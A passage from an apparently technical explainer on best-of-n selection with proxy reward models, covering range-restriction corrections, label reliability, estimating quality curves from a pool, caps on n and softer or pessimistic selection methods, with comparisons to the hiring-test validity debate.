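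The correction can overshoot or undershoot if it assumes the wrong selection process. In *Indirect Selection*, the correlation between quantitative SAT scores and ACT scores is 0.61 in the full sample but 0.49 among people who scored above 600 on the verbal SAT. One correction assumes that verbal ability affects both scores directly and gives 0.69. Another assumes that verbal ability affects ACT scores only through the quantitative SAT score and gives 0.57. Someone with data on only the selected group could not tell which estimate to trust.

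### The dispute over hiring tests

Psychologists are arguing over how much error such assumptions have caused. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that researchers had for decades substantially overcorrected for range restriction. Their revised correlations between hiring methods and job performance were mostly 0.10 to 0.20 lower than earlier estimates. For tests of general cognitive ability, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31.

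In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object to how researchers obtained the value of v, not to the formulas. Few studies report how much selection narrowed the range of scores, so researchers averaged the reported values and applied the average to every study. The reported values came mostly from studies of applicants, where the employer often used the test to hire. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had hired using other criteria. Selection on other criteria narrows the range of test scores much less, unless those criteria correlate strongly with the test. Sackett and colleagues therefore recommend making no correction unless there is a sound way to estimate the restriction.

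Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* that restriction among existing employees can be severe. They argue that a correlation as high as 0.90 between the test and the real basis for hiring is not implausible, that employers who accept 30% of applicants or fewer are not unusual, and that Sackett and colleagues' method underestimates restriction. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) add in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that missing information about restriction doesn't mean there was none. They would estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national test norms, then reduce it because applicants to a given job are more alike than the workforce as a whole.

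Hiring narrows the spread of test scores more when the test correlates more strongly with the basis for hiring. If an employer accepts the top 30% of applicants, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of test scores to 90% of its original value, while a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 64%. In *A reply to commentaries*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues say that correlations between different hiring methods are generally 0.5 or lower. They also cite an older review in which cognitive tests had an average correlation with performance of 0.34 among existing employees, but 0.26 among people hired with the help of the test. This difference fits their account, although the studies may have differed in other ways.

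One influential estimate put the standard deviation of test scores among employees at 67% of its value among applicants, while a reanalysis with an added adjustment gave 86%. Correcting an observed correlation of 0.30 for range restriction raises it to 0.42 with the first figure and 0.34 with the second. Both sides accept the correction when the spread among applicants is known. Carretta and Ree, who favour correcting, quote a recommendation from an analysis of more than 700 studies to report the corrected and uncorrected values together.

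A team using best-of-n can avoid most of this dispute by calculating v from its own scores. Borrowing v from another experiment could repeat the mistake. For example, if ρ is 0.5, best-of-4 winners should have a correlation of about 0.38, and correcting that with the v for best-of-100 would give 0.69 instead of 0.5.

### Labels are less reliable among winners

Human raters' labels are less reliable for the selected outputs than for the full set. Label reliability is the share of variance in the labels that reflects true quality. Selection reduces the variance of true quality, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce the raters' errors, so those errors account for a larger share of the variance in the labels.

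For example, suppose that 80% of the variance in labels on random outputs reflects true quality. If true quality has variance 1, the labelling error has variance 0.25. With ρ = 0.7, the variance of true quality among best-of-100 winners is 0.60, so the labels' reliability falls to 0.60/0.85, or 0.71. The table shows how this affects the correlation between proxy reward and the labels.

| Label reliability, random outputs | Label reliability, winners | Correlation with labels, random outputs | Correlation with labels, winners |
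|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

A team can predict the winners' correlation without correcting for labelling error, provided it labels both groups in the same way. The restriction formula then converts 0.63 directly into 0.33, because random labelling error adds the same amount to the residual spread in both groups. Such error also doesn't change the slope or the winners' average quality, so those tests remain valid.

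To estimate the correlation with true quality, the team also has to correct for labelling error by dividing the correlation by the square root of the label reliability. The reliability has to come from the same group of outputs as the correlation. Brown and colleagues prove that, if the team follows this rule, it can correct for labelling error and restriction of range in either order and get the same result. In the second row of the table, both orders give 0.70. If the team corrected the winners' correlation for labelling error with the reliability from random outputs, then corrected for restriction, it would get 0.67. If it corrected for restriction first and then used the winners' reliability, it would get about 0.75.

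A team can measure the reliability by having two people rate the same winners independently. If their errors are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between their ratings is the reliability. This method does not detect an error that both raters share, such as a preference for confident answers.

### Estimating the best-of-n curve from one pool

Measuring the average quality of winners directly is a simpler way to choose n. OpenAI describes a method that draws one pool of K outputs for a prompt and considers every possible group of n within it. This is more efficient than running best-of-n many times and labeling the results afresh for each new n.

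Rank the pool from the lowest score to the highest, and let q_j be the quality of the output in position j. That output wins when the group contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the j − 1 outputs below it. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the average quality of winners is

V(n) = Σ q_j · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n), for j from n to K

For example, the four answers from the beginning have qualities of 0.68, 0.69, 0.90 and 0.70, listed from lowest score to highest. For n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The second answer is selected from one of them, the third from two and the fourth from three, so the average quality of the selected answers is (0.69 + 2 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.70)/6 = 0.765.

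| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of winners | 0.743 | 0.765 | 0.750 | 0.700 |

Best-of-2 does best on this prompt. A team would average such curves over many prompts before choosing n.

A team can generate and score a large pool of outputs but label only some of them, mostly those with the highest scores. Generating and scoring an output usually costs far less than having a person judge it, and most of the pool rarely wins. In a pool of 256, more than 99% of best-of-64 winners come from the top 16 scores. A team that had planned to label 3,000 random outputs could instead draw 256 outputs for each of 150 prompts and label the top 16 on each, plus 4 chosen at random from the other 240. This also takes 3,000 labels, but about 380 of them are in the top 1% of scores, compared with 30 under the original plan. The 4 random labels, each weighted by 60 to represent all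 240 lower-scoring outputs, are needed to estimate the curve at small n.

The team can also use the labels on top-scoring outputs to help improve the proxy, much as Zhang and colleagues used strong answers to refine their rubrics. It would then need new labels to test the revised proxy.

Even a good estimate of the curve may not determine the best n precisely. On competition mathematics, Gui and colleagues estimated the best n for the Tulu-3 reward model in its usual format. They got 68 from the exact ranks, but values from 6 to 45 when they smoothed the data in different ways. The spread matters little here because the curve is nearly flat in that region. In the answer-only test, where the curve clearly fell, every estimate was 3 or 4.

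### The upper-tail average

With fewer labels, a team can calculate just the upper-tail average, which is the average quality of the highest-scoring share of outputs minus the average quality of all outputs. A negative value means the highest-scoring outputs are worse, on average, than a random pick.

The band has to suit the n that the team plans to use. Gui and colleagues match the top eighth of scores to an n of about 8, and in general the top 1/n corresponds roughly to best-of-n. Too wide a band can hide a failure at the highest scores, as in the earlier invented example, where quality rises with the score up to the 95th percentile and then falls to zero. The top eighth of outputs is 0.26 better than average, but the top 1/64 is 0.33 worse, and best-of-64 does worse than a random pick.

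On the public PPE data, Gui and colleagues compared results for the top two, four and eight of 32 responses. The three cutoffs were almost equally good at predicting where a limit on n would help. Only the results closest to zero changed sign, such as Eurus-RM-7B on programming, which was negative for the top four but slightly positive for the top eight. Tied scores did not affect the main result either, since all six negative values for the top four stayed negative however they broke the ties.

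### Caps on n

Choosing the n with the highest estimated quality risks the optimiser's curse, because that n may have done well by chance on the prompts used for the estimate. Gui and colleagues therefore tested each limit on the half of the prompts they had not used to choose it. They set a limit only if the top four responses in the half used for choosing were worse than average, and they capped n at whichever value from 1 to 32 had worked best on that half. Otherwise they kept n at 32.

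They compared this with soft selection, which picks an output at random but favours high scores, with probability proportional to exp(λu) for an output at score quantile u. Every output is equally likely when λ = 0, and the method approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows. They chose λ on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Gain over best-of-32, all 65 cases | Gain, six cases with a negative upper-tail average |
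|---|---|---|
| Cap on n | 0.0085 | 0.0924 |
| Soft selection | 0.0068 | 0.0916 |

The gains are differences in the share of correct answers, so a gain of 0.0924 is about nine percentage points. The two methods did about equally well, and the difference between them over all 65 cases could be due to chance.

Nearly all of the benefit from the cap came from the six bad cases, and the other 59 of the 65 gained roughly nothing on average. Soft selection appears to have made those 59 worse by about 0.2 percentage points on average. In four of the six bad cases the best n was 1, so capping n there means not using the reward model.

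A pool of K outputs per prompt cannot establish how reliable the proxy is for n greater than K, so Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond n = K. Estimates for n close to K also need caution, because the highest-scoring output in each pool has a weight of n/K. At n = K, the estimate for each prompt depends on that output alone. A team that plans to use best-of-64 would be better off with pools of 256 outputs than with pools of 64.

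### Softer and more pessimistic selection

If average quality never falls as the score rises, no method that uses only the ranks can beat ordinary best-of-n on the same outputs. Other selection methods are useful when average quality falls at higher scores, or when a team can't rule that out.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a method called Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of outputs for each prompt from a Poisson distribution and returns the best output. They also propose HedgeTune, which uses quality labels to find how strong selection can be before true quality starts to fall. It can set n in best-of-n or the equivalent parameter in a softer selection method.

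Pessimistic methods assume that the reward model may be wrong about unusual outputs. The method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) accepts or rejects outputs at random in a way that limits how far the selected outputs move from the base model's usual ones. The paper proves that performance does not get worse as n grows under this limit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that the method is too conservative in practice because it penalises all unusual outputs alike, including unusually good ones.

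*Best-of-Tails*, by Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), adjusts the degree of pessimism to the prompt. It estimates from the highest scores how heavy the upper tail is, then chooses a rule between ordinary best-of-n and a pessimistic one. The method needs no quality labels, but the distribution of scores alone can't distinguish excellent outputs from large scoring errors. Gui and colleagues could not include this method or Huang's in their comparison because the public data lacked information that both require.

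Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from each output's score. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical outputs, then use the size of the network's error on each new output as the penalty. The error is larger for outputs unlike the training data. The method helps only if the penalty is larger for outputs that the reward model overrates.

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an open reward model, OASST. Each cell in the table gives accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

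| Problem set | Reward model alone | Reward model minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the fall in accuracy on GSM8K, where Yu and colleagues had trained the network. On the other two datasets, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. The reward model probably predicted quality poorly on those problems, and a team with some quality labels could have found that out from the best-of-n curve before adding a penalty.
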